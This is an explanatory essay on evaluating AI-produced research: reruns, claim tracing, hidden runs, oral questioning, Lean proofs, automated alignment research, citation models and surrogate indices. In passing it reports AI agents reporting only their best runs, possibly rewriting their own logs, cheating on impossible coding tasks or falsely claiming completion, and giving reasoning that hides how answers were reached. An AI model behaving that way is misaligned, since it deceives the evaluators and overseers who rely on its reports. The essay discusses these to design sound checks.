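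Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. Their percentages are rough because the sample is small and a second reader often disagreed with the first about the novelty checks. The organisers of an evaluation can check the work more easily than these outsiders, because they run the system and can keep everything it produces.

### Rerunning the code

A checker who wants to reproduce a result needs the code and settings, because papers leave out too much. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,921 details that experts had listed as necessary for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these details. Missing settings, such as how fast a model should learn, made up about a quarter of the gaps.

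Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a package of files that contains the claims, the code, a history of what the researchers tried, and the raw results. In their tests, agents working from such packages reproduced results 64.4% of the time, a modest gain over the 57.4% for agents that had the paper and its code. The package also keeps the results in a separate folder, which is more useful for an evaluation. The organisers can hide this folder from an AI checker so that the checker cannot copy the expected numbers and report a successful reproduction.

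A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported number, but the experiment may still be a bad test of the claim. In the AI Scientist-v2 paper that passed workshop review, the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. Rerunning that code would have reproduced the overlap, and probably the same misleading result.

The checker therefore also has to test the code on cases that the paper did not report. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) lists checks for physics simulations that students make with AI. Students can try the program on a problem with a known answer, halve the time step to see whether the result stays the same, check that energy is conserved, or solve the problem by a different method. Engelhardt explains that such checks matter more now because a simulation an agent has just written lacks the history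 of use that a standard software library has. Scientists can trust such a library without reading its code because many people have used it for years and would have noticed serious faults.

Asking the same model to review its own work is the weakest of these checks, because it may well repeat its mistake. Engelhardt's rule is that the system under test should never be the only authority on whether it passed.

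Physical experiments need checking as well. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported that it had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified its products. Repeating the same faulty identification would not have revealed the problem.

### Tracing claims and sources

Next, the checker takes each important claim in the paper and looks for the log or table that supports it. The ResearchArena inspectors found two main kinds of mismatch. Some papers gave numbers that differed from the saved results, and some described methods or settings that were not in the code. A rerun can miss the second kind, because the program may still work without the feature that the paper credits for the results.

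Nobody has time to trace every sentence. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest mapping how the research question connects to the claims, assumptions, sources and tests. If an assumption is wrong, the map shows which conclusions depend on it. The researchers then name someone to check each critical point before the project moves on. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not tested the method yet, and they warn that a neat diagram can make a weak argument look stronger than it is. But checking the critical points first is sensible, since a checker with one day should spend it on the claims that would undermine the conclusion if they were false.

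References need three checks. The easiest is whether the source exists, which the ResearchArena reviewers checked by searching online databases. Somebody then has to read the source, because an agent can cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. The last check is for missing or neglected work. All three ResearchArena agents tended to compare their methods with old ones, even when their own papers mentioned newer alternatives. A program that only looks up references would miss this, but a specialist would probably notice it quickly.

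### Looking for discarded runs

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is genuine, because the agent may have run an experiment many times and reported only the best result. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and luck makes its score vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the true mean, and the agent can report this as an improvement. Both agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval benefited from repeats of this kind.

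*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a way to detect such selection. A reviewer, which can be an AI model, receives the task, the finished paper, and the code and logs of every attempt. The reviewer checks whether the test score is well above the training and validation scores and, if it is, looks for an explanation. The reviewer also checks whether the agent ran several versions and reported only the one with the best test score.

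This requires a complete record, most of which is failures. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on machine-learning research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total cost. Readers of an ordinary paper would see little of that work. Liu and colleagues would publish each dead end along with the reason it failed.

The agent should not control the record of its own runs. If it can delete or rewrite its logs, it can remove the evidence of bad runs, by accident or on purpose. Organisers can instead have separate software record every command and result somewhere the agent cannot access. They can then count the runs themselves and compare the total with the number reported in the paper.

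### Questioning the author

Doctoral examiners can also question the candidate. Several papers from 2026 argue that these answers should count for more now that a student can get a thesis or a program from an AI. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Thomas Koberda suggests that examiners change the assumptions of a theorem and ask what fails, or have the candidate reconstruct part of the proof. Celik and Al-Hashimi would ask how a conclusion changes if one of the claims behind it is revised.

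Engelhardt has tried short oral defences with physics students. The student gives an overview, explains a few passages of code and each plot, and then says why anyone should believe the result. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the student cannot memorise a script. Engelhardt now plans to remove the comments from the code beforehand, because AI-written code comes with explanations that a student could read aloud.

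Engelhardt found that real and performed understanding "separate within minutes" under this kind of questioning. The evidence is thin because it comes from one semester with two classes, of three and five students, plus earlier experience with oral exams. Koberda adds that nerves, language and disability can affect oral exam performance, and would treat the defence as one part of the evidence.

These proposals are all about people, and their reasoning does not fully apply to an AI author. Engelhardt admits that students could rehearse with an AI, but replies that anyone who practised until they could handle unpredictable questions would have learned the material. That reply is good enough for a university, which wants to know what the student understands. An evaluator of AI research also wants to know whether the system did the work as the paper describes. Fluent answers are poor evidence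 of that, because a fresh copy of the model that had only read the paper might answer just as well.

The agent that did the research may not be able to answer questions about it much better than the fresh copy. The TabPFN agent lost track of some of its work at each restart, so if asked why it dropped an idea on the second day, it might have had to work out a plausible reason from its notes.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates why fluency can mislead by imagining a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that Bob could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove much less. Carlsmith also cites research on the internal workings of language models, in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it had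 reached its answer. The model had worked backwards from the kind of false answer it was going to give.

Questions to an AI author are most useful when an examiner can check the answers. The examiner can ask where in the logs the system made a decision, and check. The examiner can also ask what would happen if the dataset were twice as large, write down the prediction, and run the experiment. A correct prediction suggests that the system understands its result, and a wrong one may reveal a hidden assumption.

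The examiner could make the answers easier to interpret by asking the same questions of a fresh copy of the model that has the paper but not the logs. If the copy does equally well, the original agent's answers are weak evidence of how it did the research. This comparison would take little effort, but it would not reveal the agent's real reasons for a decision if the logs do not contain them.

### When a computer checks the proof

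Formal mathematics avoids most of these problems. Once the proof-checking language Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it, how many attempts failed first, or whether the author can explain it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. If someone writes down a conjecture about positive whole numbers and accidentally includes zero, Lean could accept a proof that the conjecture is false, based on a case it was never meant to cover. Celik and Al-Hashimi discuss this in connection with OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They point out that people also have to work out what such a result contributes to the subject. A month later, while mathematicians were still studying that proof, OpenAI released more than 700 further manuscripts, a few of which it withdrew.

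On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The signatories, who include Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, accepted that language models can now solve important problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark.

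*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from Yicai (第一财经), explains the reasoning behind a joint declaration by 25 Fields medalists. Mathematicians want to solve famous problems because a solution has usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the proof until students can learn it from a textbook, which may take decades. Solving problems is therefore both a way to reach understanding and an indirect measure of it. If companies solve problems only for the sake of solving them, they may produce a mass of true-or-false verdicts and damage the conditions in which new ideas grow. The medalists also complain that companies have announced some solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or credit earlier work.

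More than 7,000 people had signed within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the medallists' objections to age badly because standards of understanding change. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks a whole community may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

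Nguyen may be right that mathematicians will learn to understand these proofs, but the benchmark would still only tally solved problems. Two correct proofs count the same in that tally, even if one introduces a method that others can use and the other is a long calculation with no further use. According to Koberda, mathematicians reprove, simplify and generalise a useful proof, and connect it to other work. An examiner cannot use Lean to find out which proofs mathematicians will develop in this way.

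### Safety research done by AI

The limits of checking matter most in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some researchers hope AI will do much of this research, because humans may be too slow to keep up with more capable systems.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In the first, they only have to see whether a number has gone up. In the second, which Carlsmith calls normal science, they can test ideas with experiments or mathematics. Relativity counts as normal science in this sense because physicists could test Einstein's predictions. In the third, conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in philosophy and much thinking about the future.

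A lot of alignment research is experimental. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in other ways, and others can repeat the training to check the result. But it may be impossible to test an argument about the goals of a much more capable future system until that system exists. Carlsmith notes that people have a poor record of settling such arguments.

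Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental work first, then use it to improve how researchers evaluate conceptual work. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people spot more of them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less optimistic about plans of this kind. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that such a programme could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

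Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned about training on human approval. Suppose reviewers catch most coding errors but few errors of interpretation. A model rewarded for approval will learn to avoid coding errors, but it will keep making errors of interpretation because they rarely reduce its reward. Its papers will look better to reviewers over time, while the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are worst at finding. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. People can still catch much of this behaviour fairly easily, but that may change as the work gets harder to check.

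They also doubt that experimental results are as easy to judge as Carlsmith suggests. A team can rerun a test of a model's honesty and get the same score, but someone still has to decide what the score implies about a more capable model in a situation that nobody can safely stage. Carlsmith accepts that this makes a safety assessment partly conceptual. They disagree with Carlsmith about how much depends on this conceptual step and how well people can judge it.

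Adding more papers may not help if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that it is, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024},$$

a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after reading all ten, the evaluator still sees a 10% chance that they share a false assumption and reveal nothing. The probability is then about

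$$0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.001\approx 0.051,$$

or 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher. Every experiment could pass a rerun and the conclusion would still be far too confident.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like this, which is the main reason for judging research by its lasting value. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment research cannot rely on later correction, because a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong argues that only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment, whereas progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, and developers can recover from failures there. This is a fair description of conceptual alignment research, but not of alignment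 experiments, which people can rerun.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the model to have seen them, much like a shadow evaluation. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. This would measure how often reviewers miss planted errors. It might understate how often they miss errors in real research, because a planted error may be easier to find than one that survived training because reviewers kept missing it.

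## Following the work after release

Once an artifact is public, people other than its examiners read it, try to use it, and sometimes discover that it is wrong. A delayed outcome is evidence of an artifact's value that appears only after release. Citations are the most familiar kind. Organisers can also look for independent replications, reuse of code or data, software that somebody still maintains, corrections and retractions, and prizes for old papers.

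### Citations

A citation shows that another author had a reason to mention the paper. They may have built on it, criticised it, or just listed it as related work. Citation counts also take years to become informative, and how many years depends on the paper.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled how citations build up. Their model has three ingredients. Papers that already have many citations attract more, interest fades as later work absorbs a paper's ideas, and papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly the research community responds to them for whatever reason. Together these give the number of citations a paper has at time $t$ after publication:

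$$c(t)=m\left[\exp\left(\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right)-1\right].$$

Here $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper, which the researchers set at 30, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three numbers vary by paper. Relative fitness $\lambda$ sets how many citations the paper will get in total, $\mu$ sets when they arrive, and $\sigma$ sets how spread out they are. $\Phi$ approaches 1 over time, so the lifetime total is $m(e^{\lambda}-1)$. With $\lambda=1$ that is about 52 citations, however quickly or slowly they arrive. The paper collects most of them in a time of roughly $e^{\mu}$.

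Two imaginary papers both have $\sigma=1$. The quick one has $\lambda=1$ and a typical time of two years, while the slow one has $\lambda=2$ and a typical time of twelve years.

| Years after publication | Citations of the quick paper | Citations of the slow paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 38 | 14 |
| 10 | 47 | 41 |
| 20 | 51 | 91 |
| Lifetime | 52 | 192 |

Anyone comparing the two papers' citations after two or even five years would prefer the one that ends up with fewer. Real papers behave similarly. Wang and colleagues found that papers with equal counts after two years later had different totals. Papers of similar fitness from three very different journals gathered citations at different rates at first but had nearly the same totals by year 20.

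The researchers also fitted the model to the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s. It gave a range of likely citations for each paper, and 93.5% of the papers were still within their range 25 years later. But most papers get few citations, so a high success rate across all papers is weak evidence that the model works for the famous ones. The researchers themselves found that early and late citation counts are no longer correlated for famous papers. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, reached the same conclusion from 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968. The papers that stood out after 50 years had not looked distinctive in their first ten.

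Guo and Suo (2014) say in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* that the derivation of the formula contains a mistake. If they are right, the curve still fits old citation records, but the three ingredients are less convincing as the explanation.

### Papers recognised decades late

The model cannot account for a paper that goes unnoticed for decades and then is cited heavily, which bibliometricians call a Sleeping Beauty. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) measures how common these papers are in a set of 22 million.

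For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, $c_0$, to its citations in its best year, $t_m$. If $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year $t$ and $c_t$ is the actual number of citations that year, the "beauty coefficient" is

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}.$$

Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10, its best year. The straight line from zero to that peak rises by two citations a year, so $B=0+2+4+\dots+18=90$. A paper whose yearly citations rose along that line would have a coefficient of zero.

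The highest value was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose citations did not surge until 2002. Citations also surged in 2002 for a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, and in 1994 for the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. About 80% of the thousand papers with the highest values got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so specialists who watched only their own field would have missed most of this interest.

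Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleepers and ordinary papers, which they see as evidence against judging work by short-term citations. Still, very few long-ignored papers later become well known. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counted 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52, about one in 19,000, averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), using a looser definition, puts the chance of late recognition at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no early citations.

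These studies use fixed cut-offs, which Ke and colleagues criticise as arbitrary. But an evaluation needs a cut-off, because the organisers have to stop counting at some point. Suppose a system's 50 papers have all gone nearly unnoticed after five years. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining attention later, the chance that at least one will do so is about 5%. A five-year check will therefore rarely be wrong about a neglected paper. It is much less reliable for deciding which of two well-received papers is more important.

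People can also inflate citation counts by citing themselves or trading citations with colleagues, and AI has made this easier. Penn State reports that the finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov generated nearly 400 complete papers in roughly 12 hours. If all of them cited one earlier paper, that paper would gain more citations than the slow paper in the table gets in its lifetime. Organisers can make this harder by excluding self-citations, counting how many research groups cite the work instead of how many papers do, and reading a sample of the citations to see whether anyone used the result.

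### Replication and reuse

An independent replication is better evidence that a result is correct. Replications used to be rare because each one took a researcher months and earned little credit. That is changing fast, at least for work with public code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model work through the published files of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy need not affect an article's conclusion, so the 78% is not a failure rate.

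When a replication fails, either side may have made the mistake. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* on an experiment in which Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, and with better models the researchers were at fault in a larger share of cases. Someone therefore has to find the cause of each mismatch before it counts against the paper.

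Replication counts are also easy to inflate, because a developer can rerun its own code many times and call every run a replication. Organisers should count only replications by people with no tie to the developer, and report reruns of the original files separately from studies that collect new data.

When people reuse code or data, that shows it saved them work. Reuse can begin within weeks, but popularity partly reflects convenience and fame. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 tests of language-model safety and tried to run any published code. Only 39% of the repositories ran without changes. Tests with code that ran immediately and tests by prominent authors had more citations, but citations had no detectable link to measures of code quality.

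Counting reuse requires care. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) maps links between 101 papers on AI research systems and 139 software repositories. The researchers searched the full text of seven papers for the repositories linked to them and found mentions for only 3 of 29 links. The links recorded what the curators judged to be related, and the researchers warn against reading them as citations. An organiser who wants to claim reuse should be able to point to the sentence that reports it or the line of code that loads the artifact. Download counts are weaker evidence because automated programs also download software.

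### Software that somebody still maintains

Software can stop working even when its own code hasn't changed. Chu and colleagues describe how a new version of OpenAI's Python library could break code that didn't specify which version to use. Each user then had to find their own fix, so two research groups running the same test might no longer get comparable results.

Maintenance matters particularly for AI-written code. Claude's C compiler did well on its tests even though it had become hard to repair, so a good result at release is weak evidence that anyone can maintain the software.

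The organisers can install the software on a current machine 12 and 24 months after release and check whether its tests still pass, how long bug reports from outside users have been open, and how many people unconnected with the developer have contributed. The share of original code that survives is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Code may survive because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it.

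An agent could make a neglected project look active by submitting trivial changes every day. Fixes for bugs that outsiders reported are harder to fake than a count of changes. The record should also show who made the fixes, because if an engineer has rewritten half the program, its good condition is little evidence of how well the AI system wrote it.

### Corrections, retractions and awards

A retraction usually means a result is wrong or readers can no longer trust it. The lack of a retraction is much weaker evidence that the result is right, since perhaps nobody has read the work closely. A journal can take years to retract a paper, while a developer can withdraw its own preprint overnight. Developers can also avoid a bad record by never admitting an error or by quietly replacing the file. The organisers should therefore save the version first released and look for criticism outside the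 official record.

Test-of-time awards rest on plenty of evidence about a paper's influence, but they come about a decade after publication, so they are nearly useless for comparing AI systems. They are also so rare that most good papers never get one. Nor are they independent evidence, because committee members know which papers became famous and may choose among those. An organiser can record an award but should not design the evaluation to depend on it.

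### AI-made mathematics since release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Within a day, people had found, and OpenAI had acknowledged, serious errors in three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. This is not the collection's error rate, because no group of mathematicians could have checked 722 research manuscripts by hand in that time. The share can only rise as people read more of them, unless OpenAI posts corrected versions. Manuscripts with a complete computer-checked proof are much less likely to add to it.

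Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simpler proofs can appear much sooner than citations and are arguably a better sign of a result's value, since people have to understand what makes an argument work before they can simplify it. They also address part of the Fields medallists' complaint, because other people were developing the result instead of just recording it as solved. But the hypothesis was one of the best-known assumptions in the subject, and an equally good proof about an obscure problem might go unread for years.

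### A thousand economics papers

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), at the University of Zurich, has produced a much larger body of comparable work. From January to April 2026 its agents wrote 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes, subsidies and laws, picking the questions, downloading public data and running the analyses themselves. The project releases its failures as well as its successes, so outsiders can see what share of its attempts succeed.

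An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares the papers two at a time in a tournament that also includes human papers from two leading journals. The human papers win 82.9% of their matches. To find out why, Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, had a model condense each paper's research idea into a paragraph, without the results, and had two other models rate the paragraphs. Gemini scored how well the full paper carried out the idea. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, so Li attributes about 71% of the gap to ideas. Only seven of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both.

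The AI papers also resembled one another. Three-quarters used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in places affected by a policy with changes in other places. Only about a quarter of the human papers used it.

Li's comparison puts the AI papers at a disadvantage. A leading journal had already accepted the human papers, while nobody had selected the AI papers. The two models that rated the ideas had also learned from past publication decisions, so they would probably have rated ideas from leading journals above those in ordinary human drafts too. The result shows that a typical APE paper falls short of an article in a top journal, but not how it compares with a typical working paper by an economist.

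*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) found that APE's papers did better in the tournament when there were many earlier papers on similar topics. The human papers showed no such pattern, though there were only 41 of them, and Zampa calls the evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, an evaluation that assigns only well-studied topics would make a system look stronger than it is.

A tournament that compares papers' texts cannot establish whether their findings are right. The project's leaders did not know how good the papers were, because they could not pay experts to review a thousand of them. So they turned to AI checkers, which they tested first. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that the best checker found 99% of errors in July 2026, compared with about 30% eighteen months earlier. The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error, and the checkers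 found a smaller share when a paper had several. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to when a person should take over.

The AI check of the 1,000 papers found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result. *The Economist* then arranged a rough comparison with human work, in the report Cowen quotes. Refine, a company that checks research, picked 100 papers at random from those the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person looked over the serious errors. This review flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

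*The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. The checkers and procedures differed, and referees had already reviewed the journal papers. Part of the gap between 84% and 10% is probably real, but measuring how much would require running one checker on a mixed set of AI papers and human working papers.

These evaluations also don't fully measure delayed outcomes. They judge the papers and their files but don't count how often economists or governments have relied on a paper. Such a count would come closest to measuring whether policy research serves its purpose, though it is still early for one because the oldest APE papers are less than a year old.

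### What else moves the signals

A famous laboratory gets more readers than an unknown one, so it will collect more citations for the same work, but readers will also find its mistakes sooner, as they did with OpenAI's manuscripts. Pataranutaporn (2025) found that even AI reviewers rated the same economics papers higher when they carried the names of top authors or elite institutions. The best remedy is to compare an AI paper with human papers that had a similar audience, ideally from the same laboratory.

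The AI label may instead lead researchers to ignore good work, if they value work partly because a person came up with it, as Hall and Myers suggest may be true of political questions. Organisers cannot hide the label for years, and some journals now require authors to disclose their use of AI in the published article. But organisers could estimate the label's effect by showing researchers the same abstracts with and without it, and asking which papers they would read or build on. The answers would only roughly predict what researchers will cite, but they would show whether the bias is large.

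AI systems also cite papers. In Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), *How do we know if writing is AI?*, a commercial detector classified at least one 300-word passage as AI-written in almost half of the economics papers on the preprint site arXiv and in roughly a quarter of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. If the models behind this writing tend to find or favour papers by similar models, AI work will gain citations without any person having judged it useful, even if nobody intends this. The organisers can at least separately report citations from papers that disclose heavy AI use.

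The same figures mean that a purely human comparison group is hard to find. In practice, the comparison is between a system working largely alone and people using whatever tools they like, and the report should describe it that way. This comparison is probably more useful than a purely human one for anyone deciding how to staff a laboratory.

People often improve AI work after its release. A co-author may repair the argument, add a better experiment or rewrite the introduction, and later readers will cite the improved version. The simpler proofs found in October are evidence that the original result was worth having, but the people who found them deserve the credit for the simplification. Organisers should record who made each change.

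### Registering and matching

Before release, the organisers write down which signals they will use, where the counts will come from and when they will take them, for instance 6, 12, 24 and 60 months after release. They store the plan somewhere that timestamps it. Otherwise, they could get a flattering result by watching ten signals for five years and reporting only the best one.

In their study of research agents, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin recorded six expected regularities on May 17, 2026, each with an observation that would count against it, and then inspected 25 new repositories. One regularity was that systems producing open-ended work need longer for each round, so a round of under ten minutes would count against it. They found no such case using measured running times, but two using the time limits set in the software. A plan for following the work after release therefore has to define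 each measurement exactly, so that an organiser cannot get a preferred result by choosing the definition later.

Next, the organisers match each artifact with human work from the same field and month, released in the same way. A preprint should be compared with other preprints, not with peer-reviewed journal articles. The month matters because the number of papers that could cite the work keeps changing. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) reports substantial recent growth in economics working papers, so a paper from 2026 may collect more citations in two years than an equally good paper from 2021 did. The organisers should choose the matched papers before any citation counts exist, or somebody may be tempted to pick weak ones.

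Evaluators then follow every artifact from a fixed number of runs, including the dull ones, and report each artifact's percentile among the works it was matched with. A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw count, since 12 citations in two years may be a lot in one field and very few in another.

Suppose an AI paper has 12 citations after 24 months, and 28 of its 40 matched papers have fewer. That puts it at the 70th percentile. Because 40 papers is a small sample, the organisers should also give a margin of error. Here the Wilson score interval runs from the 55th to the 82nd percentile, so the paper is probably better cited than the average match, but it could be only slightly ahead.

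Suppose the AI paper drew its citations early and has gained only five more by 60 months. Ten of the 28 papers that were behind it might have overtaken it by then, and one of the 12 that were ahead might have fallen behind it.

| | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the AI paper | 12 | 17 |
| Matched papers with fewer citations | 28 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Percentile | 70th | 48th |
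| 95% interval | 55th to 82nd | 33rd to 63rd |

The paper now looks ordinary. If interest had built more slowly but lasted longer, it could equally have risen to the 90th percentile. Both counts were accurate, and the organisers should publish both, because the 24-month figure describes how people first received the paper.

The report should give separate percentiles for citations, reuse and correctness. If someone disproves the paper's main claim in month 40, its citations may increase as others discuss the mistake, and an average of the three signals would hide the refutation. Readers most need to know about the refutation, so the report should state it before any percentile.

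A single paper is also weak evidence about the system that wrote it. If a system's papers were no different from their matches, their percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. The average over 20 papers would then have a standard error of about $29/\sqrt{20}\approx 6.5$ points, provided the papers address separate questions and their citations don't all depend on the same research trend. An average at the 70th percentile would be strong evidence that the system's work is better cited than comparable human work, while an average at the 55th could easily be luck.

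## Reaching a verdict before the long-run evidence arrives

If a developer replaces its model every four months, then by the time a paper has a three-year record, the system that produced it is nine generations old. Even a six-month check comes after the next model has gone on sale. Anyone choosing a system this month needs a judgement based on evidence available within weeks of the run.

Models can change a lot over nine generations. In the SnyderBench comparison, GPT-4's study designs rarely beat Snyder's, while GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly always did. A careful long-run verdict on GPT-4's designs would have been correct but almost useless to someone considering Astra.

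### What an old verdict can still do

Organisers who keep the early scores can use them to improve future evaluations. Three years on, they can see which examiners praised papers that later failed, and give those examiners less weight. They can also see which early signals predicted how the papers turned out, and stop using the others.

Businesses already check early signals in this way. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers had to wait 18 months once for real revenue figures to find out which of two shortcuts worked. One combined several early signals into a forecast, and after the first month its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the real 18-month figures. The other chose whatever raised revenue over the first one to six months, and it did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

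Organisers can also use old verdicts to compare generations of models when their papers are the same age. If each model's papers have done better after 12 months than the previous model's had, the newest model will probably continue the trend, though this isn't guaranteed.

### What makes an early signal a valid substitute

A surrogate measure is an early signal used in place of a delayed outcome it is thought to predict. For example, cancer researchers use tumour size in place of survival. Companies often use a simpler version, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". This is the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a fixed factor. Applied to research, it would mean multiplying two-year citations by a constant, which would rank the quick and slow papers from the previous section in the wrong order.

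Correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a surrogate valid. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989. For a comparison of AI systems it reads

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

Here $W$ is the system that wrote the paper, $Y$ is the paper's eventual value, $S$ stands for the early signals, and $X$ for facts fixed beforehand, such as the field. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once an evaluator has the early signals and the field, learning which system wrote the paper should not change the forecast of its value. Suppose papers from an old model and a new model have equal scores from examiners and have all survived an early replication. If the new model's papers still tend to do worse over five years, the signals omit something that affects long-run value, so they fail the condition.

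Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one forecast,

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\ X=x],$$

which is the average eventual value of past work with the same signals. Suppose that among older papers, each extra point from examiners went with a gain of 4 percentile points in five-year standing, and a successful outside replication went with a gain of 10. A new system's papers score 1.5 points higher than the old system's, and 20 percentage points more of them replicate. The index then predicts an improvement of $1.5\times4+0.2\times10=8$ percentile points.

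The forecast also requires a fair comparison between systems, which organisers can arrange by giving both systems the same questions. In addition, the link between early signals and eventual value has to be the same in the old data as in the new. Athey and colleagues call this comparability and remark that researchers rarely state it formally. It is probably the hardest condition to meet for AI research, because nearly all papers with a five-year record are by people, and signs of care such as tidy references are weaker evidence of value in a language model's paper.

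Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of data from four places. They tried to estimate the programme's long-term effect in Riverside without using Riverside's long-term results or the record of who had been assigned to training in the other three places. Six quarters of early data gave a close estimate, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate based on the actual long-term outcomes. A good surrogate can therefore be more precise as well as faster, because it excludes later chance variation unrelated to the programme.

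Athey and colleagues could check the result only because the nine years had already passed. When the old data don't record the treatment and the new data don't include the outcome, researchers can't test whether Prentice's condition holds. They therefore propose a "library" of surrogates that have worked in several studies. For AI research, the first entries could come from old verdicts.

Forecasts of long-run results make considerable errors even in favourable settings. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared two-week forecasts at Netflix with results after two months. The longer test also approved 79% of the changes that the forecasts would have approved, but the forecasts caught only 65% of the changes that the longer test approved. An evaluator of AI research has to forecast years ahead instead of weeks, and has few similar cases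 to learn from, while Netflix has hundreds.

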